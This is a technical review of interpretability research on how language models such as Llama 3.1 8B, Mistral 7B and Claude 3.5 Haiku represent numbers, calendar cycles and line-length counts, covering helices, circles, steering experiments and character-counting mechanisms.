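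However, the helix only partly describes how the model represents numbers. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the rise was only 5.16 with the helix, compared with 6.65 with the principal components. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is less direct than the evidence for the helix. At the last token, a helix for the sum a + b describes the activation well and can replace it in interventions. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from this that the model reaches the sum by rotation.

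### Six plus August is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses this number system for calendar questions. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 to February.

They studied months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with ordinary addition. To find where the model combines its two inputs, they used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small subspace to contain one chosen piece of information, such as the starting month. Suppose prompt 1 asks for six months after October and prompt 2 for two months after April. If h₁ and h₂ are their activations, the intervention replaces h₂ with

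h₂ + R·Rᵀ(h₁ − h₂)

where the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. This gives the second activation the first one's coordinates inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. If the subspace contains the starting month, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts R until such swaps give the expected answer as often as possible.

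At the last token, the model's activations switched from encoding the inputs to encoding the answer in layer 18's MLP, the non-linear part of the layer that processes each token separately. Just before the MLP, an eight-dimensional subspace was enough to swap the starting weekday in 98.7 per cent of test pairs, and another was enough to swap the interval in 98.5 per cent. Just after it, a third subspace could swap the answer in 98.3 per cent. In the month task, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points across this MLP. Ordinary addition showed the same switch at layer 18, although its two inputs were harder to separate beforehand, with success rates of 62 and 64 per cent.

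If the model were rotating around a calendar circle, the answer should appear on that circle at this point. Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probes from the earlier work and found the circle for the starting day or month on its own token through most of the network. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18.

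This absence is only weak evidence against rotation. The probes searched the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had found that the answer circle in Mistral was not visible there until they removed the effects of the starting day and the interval. The probes might have missed a faint circle at layer 18 for the same reason. A stronger test is to move the answer from one kind of prompt to another.

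### Two routes to September

Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activation that contains the answer from an addition prompt to a calendar prompt. For example, after they copied it from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months, the model would be expected to answer February if it treats 14 as a month. Around layer 18, copying produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the unaltered model correctly answers questions with sums in that range.

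They also copied in the opposite direction. When the source was "six months after August" and the target was an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across the month prompts, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. The extra hundred probably appears because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the copied part doesn't specify one. The intervention never made a month name more likely, which suggests the copied information was still a number and not yet a month.

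Two questions with the same answer show this most clearly. Three months after June is 6 + 3 = 9, and ten months after November is 11 + 10 = 21. The answer to both is September. If the model were rotating round a circle of months, the two sums would be the same point by the time it had an answer. But after Feucht and colleagues copied them to addition prompts, the first kind of question led to 9 and the second to 21. On circles with other periods, the two sums have these angles:

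| Period of the circle | Angle for 9 | Angle for 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (months) | 270° | 270° |
| 10 | 324° | 36° |
| 5 | 288° | 72° |
| 2 | 180° | 180° |

The circles with periods 10 and 5 distinguish the sums. The output does not require this distinction, because both prompts should give the same probabilities for the twelve months. The distinction comes from the method of calculation, and later layers have to discard it.

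The copied sums also help locate the model's mistakes. The model gives the wrong month for questions such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

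They also cite the model's errors as evidence against rotation. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31 per cent for larger ones. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. However, the size of this drop depends on the prompt. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the same model the month prompts from the earlier study and compared only the logits of the twelve months. It answered 95 per cent of the 144 questions correctly, which means it got at least nine in ten right among the 78 that pass the end of the year. The copying experiments are therefore better evidence against rotation than the errors are.

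### The shared neurons

To see which number features the model was using, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Without further training, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 also revealed circles in the layer 18 activations for months, weekdays and hours.

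They then used the probes to change the answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, or July, so turning each circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer to June. This worked on average, but the effect was clear only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal radius. It largely failed for some prompts, including "three months after January". The circles affect the answer, but at their normal size they do not seem to determine it alone.

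The MLP at layer 18 has over 14,000 neurons, the units that each add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 whose vectors lay most strongly in the subspace that contains the answer to an addition problem. The neurons that met the same threshold for months and weekdays were all among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours. The researchers then either set the 28 neurons to zero or kept them and set all the others in that MLP to zero. This is how accuracy changed, in per cent:

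| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

So these few neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to the four tasks. Other parts of the model must also contribute, because accuracy stays well above chance without these neurons.

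The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron in this model takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them. For example, in the hours task, one reading of a period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the interval is one more than a multiple of five. In that task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading for each input like this. The formulas for adding angles also require multiplication. When the task is to find the time four hours after 18:00, each group's combined output points roughly to the angle for 22 on its own circle. Two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones, and removing only them shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

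Weekdays fit this account less neatly, partly because they have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums to addition prompts, the outputs were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best when they treated Saturday as 0, a result they could not explain well. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, which is the same point as 0 on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the only periods they used to steer weekdays.

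The same overlap means that these three circles cannot be enough to work out weekdays. One day after Monday would give 5 + 1 = 6, and six days after Saturday would give 10 + 6 = 16. The answers are Tuesday and Friday, but 6 and 16 are at the same point on all three circles. The model must use some other information to tell them apart.

### Where the two findings meet

The two sets of interventions affect different stages of the model. Haim and McNamee compared these stages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To change the starting month, they took the difference between the average activations for two months and added it to the activation at the month token. This worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. To change the answer directly, they made a similar change at the last token, which worked mainly in the last third. The pattern was the same for weekdays and arithmetic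 with clock times.

Engels and colleagues swapped the circle on the day or month token. The swaps stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the starting day or month to the last token. Feucht and colleagues studied what happens next, at the last token around layer 18. If the circle swap changes August to September, the model will then compute 6 + 9 instead of 6 + 8 and answer March instead of February. It would give the same answer if it were rotating round a circle of months. The swap changes an input to the calculation, so it can't show which method of addition the model uses.

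The measurements are compatible, but Engels and colleagues also concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues provide strong evidence against this for the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites the work of Feucht and colleagues as showing that a model can have a circular representation without computing with it. The model may well add by rotation, but the circles involved have the periods of decimal numbers, not those of the calendar.

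The model could still use the calendar circle in the step before addition, to get from "August" to 8. The swaps suggest that position on the circle is enough for this step, at least in the models that Engels and colleagues tested. But no one has traced how the model converts a month's position on the circle to a number, or how it later converts 14 to February.

It is also unclear whether the result generalizes. Feucht and colleagues examined one model and only questions that count forwards, so the model might handle a question such as "What month is four months before July?" differently. The earlier swaps were on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and neither has been tested by copying sums between calendar and addition prompts. Testing Mistral would be more informative, because its late answer circle was the original reason to suspect rotation. If sums of 9 and 21 were already indistinguishable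 in Mistral when the answer first appeared, it would be calculating with the months in a way that Llama 3.1 8B apparently does not.

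## Do the points between two weekdays mean anything?

When Engels and colleagues swapped one day for another, they moved the activation between the seven points on the circle that represent days. The circle also has points in between, such as the one halfway from Monday to Tuesday. If the model uses the circle to represent a continuous quantity, such as time, these points should mean something, and a small step along the circle should change the output slightly and sensibly. Or the model may just have seven separate states that lie in a ring, and the circle is only a curve the researchers drew through them.

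Engels and colleagues found some evidence for continuity. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30 and projected them onto the plane that best separates the seven days. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. But the evidence consists of two plots, with no comparison with phrases unrelated to time and no test of whether the shifts affect the model's output.

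### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a stronger case by moving activations through the gaps between weekdays. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the activation at layer 28 of 32 on the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for each answer to get seven centroids, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid and joins Sunday back to Monday.

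They fitted a second curve to the outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. To compare two such lists, p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = (1/√2)·‖√p − √q‖,

which takes the square root of every probability before measuring the straight-line distance. Two outputs that are certain of different days are at distance 1. An output that is certain of Monday is at distance 0.54 from an even split between Monday and Tuesday. If Llama were certain of every answer, all seven outputs would be equally far apart. They form a circle because the little probability that is left over goes mostly to neighbouring days.

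Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether distances along the two curves match. They also steered from each day to every other day in 50 small steps, once along the activation curve and once in a straight line. At each step they measured the distance from the model's output p to the nearest point q on the output curve, as −log Σ√(p·q), and added up these distances. They did the same for months and for two tasks without a cycle, counting forward through the alphabet and working out people's ages.

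| Task | Correlation with output curve, along activation curve | Correlation with output curve, straight line | Total departure from output curve, curved path | Total departure from output curve, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and sometimes words that are not days became more likely than any single day.

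The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that the two curves have the same shape. Both pass through the days in the same order, so the distance between two days along either curve depends mostly on how many steps apart they are. Any two loops with seven roughly equal steps would give a correlation close to 1, even if one of them passed through the corners of a regular simplex. The straight-line correlation of 0.89 is more informative. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances round the loop, so 0.89 suggests that the loop bends out of its plane.

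The steering comparison is also slightly biased toward the curved path. On that path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 main principal components of the activation and kept the rest for that prompt. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation with a blend of averages. Some of the straight path's extra departure may come from losing the rest of the activation.

### Smoothness near the output

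Goodfire's summary of this work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, calls the match striking because the two geometries "need not align at all". That is true of an early layer, but layer 28 is only a few layers before the softmax, and a softmax readout would produce much of the match by itself.

At the final layer, every log-odds is linear in the activation, so the probabilities change continuously when the activation does. If the activation moves at constant speed round the ideal softmax circle described earlier, the output's speed in Hellinger distance is almost constant at radius r = 2. At r = 5 the output moves 1.2 times as fast halfway between two days as it does at a day, and at r = 10 it moves 2.6 times as fast. The answer can therefore change smoothly from Monday to Tuesday even if the points between them mean nothing. The halfway point gives each day a probability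 of about one half, whether or not any text ever produces that activation.

The same circle explains part of what went wrong on the straight paths. At r = 5, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 1.1 of the centre. The highest weekday logit falls from 5 to 1, so a word whose logit stays the same becomes more than 50 times as likely relative to the most likely day. Unrelated words could then appear in the output. But among the seven days, a flat circle would still give Tuesday and Wednesday the highest probabilities at the midpoint, 0.29 each, compared with 0.14 each for Monday and Thursday. A direct jump from Monday to Thursday requires more dimensions, as did the sentence about the clinic that opens only on those two days. For that sentence, the straight path's mixture of Monday and Thursday would be the right output. It counts as unnatural here because Wurgaft and colleagues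 took their natural outputs from questions with a single answer.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* argues that, when activations define a softmax, the natural measure of the distance between them is the distance between their output distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues call it the closest work to their own. They also ran their experiment in reverse, starting with a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the paths they found, against 42 per cent for a straight line. This result fits the softmax explanation as well as it fits theirs.

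In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the same four tasks and the same layer but trained a small network to find the paths. The network learned from distances between outputs, without being told which day each activation belonged to or the order of the days. Its paths stayed closer to the output curve than the fitted spline did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The researchers explicitly don't claim that a smooth manifold exists in the model, because their data form clusters, with a few hundred facts and about 21 paraphrases of each. They claim only that a curved approximation is useful for steering, and their results support that.

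### Steps at layer 2

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged the continuous reading by steering much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", fitted a closed spline through the seven centroids at the day token in layer 2, and moved the activation around the spline in equal steps. They measured the effect at the full stop. An arithmetic question could force the model to pick a day, because the seven day names hold 74 per cent of the next-token probability at the end of the question. At the full stop of these sentences, they hold about 2 per cent.

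The output now changed in steps, hardly moving while the activation was near a day and moving quickly in the gap between two days. The activations at later layers did the same, and the contrast between days and gaps grew from layer 3 to layer 31. The softmax makes some steps of its own when the model is confident, but it cannot affect the activations before it, so these steps develop inside the network.

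Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change, in line with the earlier result. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test on the arithmetic questions and again found steps when they steered the day token at layer 2. On these questions, early and late steering differ in the token as well as the layer. Steering the day token no longer has any effect by layer 22, because the model has already moved the information elsewhere, and steering the answer token has no effect before layer 18. Since Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by ordinary decimal addition, it may also have to assign the starting day a single number before it can add, which would produce steps in this task for a separate reason.

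### Seven minima in sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at each point in and around the circle. They calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each number of the layer 2 activation changes each number of the layer 28 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. This number had seven minima across the plane, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

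Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect downstream, with sharp boundaries between them. Seven plateaus would suggest seven states. This table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them:

| Model | All directions (norm) | Along the circle | Towards or away from the centre | A random direction off the circle |
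|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The effect is large along the circle in two of the three models. It is modest in all other directions and absent in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the difference on the circle itself is about 12 per cent, which is smaller than the striking map of spokes suggests.

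Gupta and colleagues tested whether the pattern comes only from the seven day names in the vocabulary, whose logits change a lot during steering even when their probabilities are tiny. When they removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output, the total change became much smaller but still had seven peaks. Looking at single tokens, they found that the logit for each day name changed most near its own day, so it had one peak instead of seven. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated words, whose unembedding vectors were no more similar to those of the weekdays than a random word's. They conclude that the day names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

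They are careful about how much the plateaus prove, because nobody knows yet what causes them or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places where real activations occur. The gaps might also look unusual because a spline is a poor guess at where the intermediate points would be. Layer 2 calls for extra caution because the network has barely changed its starting vector by then, and the vocabulary has no name between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Seven separate inputs should give seven clusters there, just as a softmax should give smooth changes at the output. The better test is to give the model an input that could belong in the gaps.

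### Time of day

The points between two weekdays don't seem to represent the time of day, even though late Monday is close to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 3pm on Monday", with 22 different hours and all seven days, and read the activation at the day token. The hour and the day were almost completely separate. The first principal component tracked the hour, and the circle of days lay in the plane of the second and third. 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours was outside that plane.

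The small remainder followed the pattern that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early hours shifted towards the day before and late hours towards the day after. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If position on the circle tracked time evenly through the week, it would move about 2.1 degrees an hour, or roughly 24 degrees between noon and 11pm. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the hours.

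To test whether the model uses these shifts, Gupta and colleagues gave it prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. When they moved the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle, up to halfway to the next or previous day, at each layer from 2 to 28, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also moved the activation the same distance along the average difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part that runs along the circle. This made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Moving it in a random direction had almost no effect.

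This is the strongest result in the paper because it includes a comparison that works. The day token carries the time of day, and the model uses it, but along a different direction. This also fits the revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, in which separate features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. The test covers only predicted hours, so a shift towards Tuesday might still change some other output, such as the day on which a late-night journey ends.

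### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other concepts might still fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used some to find the plane and plotted the layer 28 activations at the last token for the rest. The gaps looked full at first because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

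Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, not the day. They replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. This removes any shift that the preceding text gives to all seven days, but would not remove a rotation around the circle. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Different texts therefore shifted the whole circle, and sometimes changed its size, but didn't rotate it much.

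These results concern only weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this concept may be especially discrete because it has only seven values. They suggest colour as a better candidate for a continuous concept. Wurgaft and colleagues have a clearer case outside language, a network they trained to predict video frames of a car rocking up and down a hill. Steering along a curve fitted to the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path gave a blurred or ambiguous car. Because the car can be at any position between two others, natural activations exist all along the curve.

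The seven clusters weaken the case for using the fitted curve as a scale. An activation between Monday and Tuesday should not be read as "Monday evening", and a steering method that stops there may leave the model in a state it never enters by itself. The weekdays still aren't seven one-dimensional features, though, because neighbouring days have overlapping directions in the plane.

### Distance from the centre as confidence

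Points between two weekdays could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that divide an event between two days, ranging from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. They used every pair of days in both orders and read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of round it. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for a fully certain sentence. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted circle's radius, while the angle stayed about as close to one of the two days (0.22 days away, compared with 0.19 before). When a sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the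 activations lined up with that day. Five other sets of phrases, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

This looks like a magnitude code, in which a vector's size carries information that its direction does not. The angle gives a day and the radius gives the strength of the commitment to it. A simple blend of the two days' vectors would behave differently. An equal blend of Monday and Wednesday, for example, would point at Tuesday with 0.62 of the original radius.

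The softmax circle also links a smaller radius to a less confident prediction, but the details don't match well enough to treat this as a confirmation. At Monday's angle, shrinking the radius by 23 per cent from r = 5 lowers Monday's probability from 0.76 to 0.67, and nearly all the remaining probability is split equally between Tuesday and Sunday. Wednesday gets less than 0.01, which is a poor fit for "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday". For an even split between Monday and Tuesday, the softmax circle would place the activation halfway between them, where each has a probability of 0.48 without any reduction in radius. Gupta and colleagues saw no such movement.

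The mismatch makes sense because the model is not about to output a day at the full stop, so the softmax does not require it to represent weekday probabilities there. The radius seems closer to what Olah meant by scaling, where a longer vector is a stronger instance of the same feature. It may even depend more on the wording than on uncertainty about the day. A sentence split evenly between two days uses a weaker word for both, and "sometimes on Monday" might shorten the vector even if the sentence mentions no second day.

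An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues comes closer to the situation the softmax describes. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday and grouped the questions by the size of the interval, because the model is less sure of the answer when the interval is long. At the answer token in layer 70, the groups formed concentric circles arranged along a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for the first three groups still produced the days in order, with the probability more spread out in each group of longer intervals. We would expect this from the softmax if the less certain circles are smaller. But the circles also differ in their position along the cylinder, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from that of radius.

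Changing only the radius would separate them. Engels and colleagues varied the radius at the starting day's token when they swept Mistral's weekday plane, but they recorded only which day had the highest logit, not how far ahead it was.

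## What if the output is a yes-or-no choice and the model must count?

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model has to recognise when the next word won't fit, because the next token should then be a newline. This choice has only two options, compared with seven for questions about weekdays. The choice depends on the number of characters already on the line, which the model never has to output.

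*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, makes this choice. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", adding it and the space before it would make the line 51 characters long, so the model should output a newline. If the next word is "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters, so it fits. The model's input does not include the number of characters in each token.

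The softmax identity makes the log-odds of a newline against "aluminum" linear in the final activation, with direction g(newline) − g(aluminum). The direction for "tin" is different, and the log-odds of a newline against all other tokens combined are not linear in general. But one direction can still control the whole decision. If adding a vector u to the final activation raises the newline's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged, then adding t·u raises the log-odds of a newline against everything else by exactly t. When contexts differ only in how likely a line break is, we can predict a direction of this kind from the log-odds argument, but we can't predict anything about the character count from it.

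### Locating the count

Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They traced which features led to the newline in the "aluminum" example. At the last word before the break, two features responded to the character count in the line, one at about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. On texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, they found ten such features, whose ranges overlap and widen at higher counts.

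The overlap suggested that each feature covered part of a curve. To see the curve, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a curve similar to a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

A linear probe would not have revealed this shape. After layer 1, one probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but as with historical years, this does not show that the counts lie on a line. Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress until they looked at the features.

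Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Setting the activation's coordinates in the subspace to zero at one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The second intervention changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example. For a chosen count c, it replaced an activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

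where μ_c is the average activation for count c. The researchers did this at three neighbouring early layers for the last token, with a matching change to the token before it. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

They also disrupted the count by changing the text. Some of the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that count characters attend to the previous newline. In records of changes to code, the same heads also attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length shifted their attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code. The result with "@@" is good evidence that the researchers had found the right heads, because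 they chose that string based on what those heads do in other text.

### Resolution under noise

A straight line could also store the count, but it would need much larger vectors to keep neighbouring counts apart. To compare the two, suppose that no activation may be further than 1 from the centre, and that every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. We place 150 counts evenly along three shapes and ask how often noise makes a count look more like a given neighbour than like itself. The six-dimensional curve combines three circles, on which the point goes round once, twice and three times:

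(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

| Shape | Greatest distance from centre | Distance between neighbours | Error rate between two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 | 37% |
| Circle | 1 | 0.042 | 15% |
| Six-dimensional curve | 1 | 0.090 | 1.2% |
| Straight line as long as the six-dimensional curve | 6.7 | 0.090 | 1.2% |

A straight line of the same length separates neighbouring counts as well as the curve does (last row), but its ends are 6.7 times as far from the centre. The curve's advantage is that it fits a long path into a small space. This matters in a transformer because most layers rescale the activation before using it, which removes much of the benefit of a very long vector. *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (2025) makes a similar argument about models of animal memory, where a longer path leaves room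 for more distinct positions at the same spacing.

Giving each count its own perpendicular axis would separate neighbours even better, but it would take 150 dimensions. With only six, some distant counts have to overlap. On the curve in the table, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 31 apart and rises just above zero again at 53. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall, which they call ringing, in Haiku. They argue it is the best compromise between separating counts and using few dimensions.

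The toy curve is a closed loop, so count 150 is next to count 1, whereas the real curve is open. Haiku's counts are also noisier than the last rows of the table suggest. After layer 1, a set of probes that chose among the 150 counts were typically off by 5 characters, although the representation became sharper over the next few layers.

### Comparing the count with the width

To find how much room is left, the model must compare the current count with the line width. Haiku stores the width of each earlier line at the newline that ends it, on a similar curve. An attention head can compare the two because it multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, then takes the dot product of the results. The head attends more strongly to earlier tokens with larger dot products.

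If both numbers were angles on a circle, one matrix could rotate the count forward by a fixed angle ε. The dot product would then be

cos(θ_width − θ_count − ε),

which is highest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very close to this, and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, with the best match where the two numbers were equal. After one head's matrices, the similarity reached almost 1, and the best match was between a count and a slightly larger width. Another head from the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such pattern.

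One boundary head is not enough because its output can be nearly the same at different distances from the end of the line, as one head's was with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku adds the outputs of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum is a curve that spaces the distances more evenly. Two dimensions hold 92 per cent of the curve's variance. As before, removing these dimensions mainly affected newline predictions. Replacing the average vector for one distance with that for another changed the probability of a newline.

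The head could make this comparison with one-dimensional codes if it can also use a constant part of the activation. It could then turn the count into (count, 1) and the width into (1, −width), whose dot product is count − width. This rises steadily as the line fills up, and a competing token with a fixed score could supply a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues overlook the constant and argue that one-dimensional codes would make the comparison impossible, because the head could only multiply the count by the width. At a count of 40, a width of 100 would then score twice as high as a width of 50, although far more room is left. The task does not strictly require the curve, though the curve makes it easy to detect one particular distance.

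Making the curve also takes several heads. In the first layer, each of the five main counting heads adds a vector along roughly one line, and only their sum is curved. Each head makes a rough estimate of the character count, at about four characters for each token since the newline, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

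### Does the next word fit?

About 90 per cent of the way through the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves are only slightly bent. If we treat them as straight, the relevant part of the activation is

r·u + n·w

where r is the number of characters remaining, n is the length of the next token, and u and w are perpendicular vectors of length one. Its dot product with w − u is n − r. For "aluminum" this is 9 − 8 = 1, so the word doesn't fit. For "tin" it is 4 − 8 = −4, so it does. A flat boundary therefore separates the two cases. (The paper prints the condition for a break as r − n ≥ 0, but by its own definitions that is when the word fits.)

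Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from the average activations, using three dimensions, and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranks a random position that needs a newline above a random position that doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because they used the length of the true next token, while Haiku has to predict the next word. They report no intervention on this boundary, so the evidence that the model uses it is weaker than the evidence for the early count. They also say that the account must be incomplete, because it does not explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

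The real output also involves more than a yes-or-no choice, because the count affects which words the model predicts both before and after a line break. Some late features that raise the probability of a newline also lower the probability of long tokens, which makes sense because a word that continues the line must fit in the remaining space. After a line break, other features record how much space was left unused. If a line ended 12 characters early, the next word probably needs at least 12 characters, or it would have fitted on that line.

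### Replication in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so Sinii and Balagansky repeated part of the Haiku work using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, February 2026), they wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where the line should end.

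Accuracy did not depend on model size alone. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was right at 19.7 per cent of line ends, while the smaller Pythia-410m was right at 63.8 per cent. The Gemma 2 models reached 71 to 78 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more than size, but they did not test this by training models on different texts.

They then fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. For the layer where it worked best, they also calculated how much of the variance among the average activations lay in the first three principal components:

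| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The main finding held in most of these models. The averages formed a smooth, ordered curve in a few dimensions, and features from sparse autoencoders peaked at different counts along the line, much as in Haiku. But the best layer was never one of the first two, and the fourth to sixth components rarely showed the clear twist seen in Haiku. GPT-2 had a much weaker curve. Good probe results did not guarantee good predictions, since Pythia-160m had a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicted only 36.1 per cent of the newlines.

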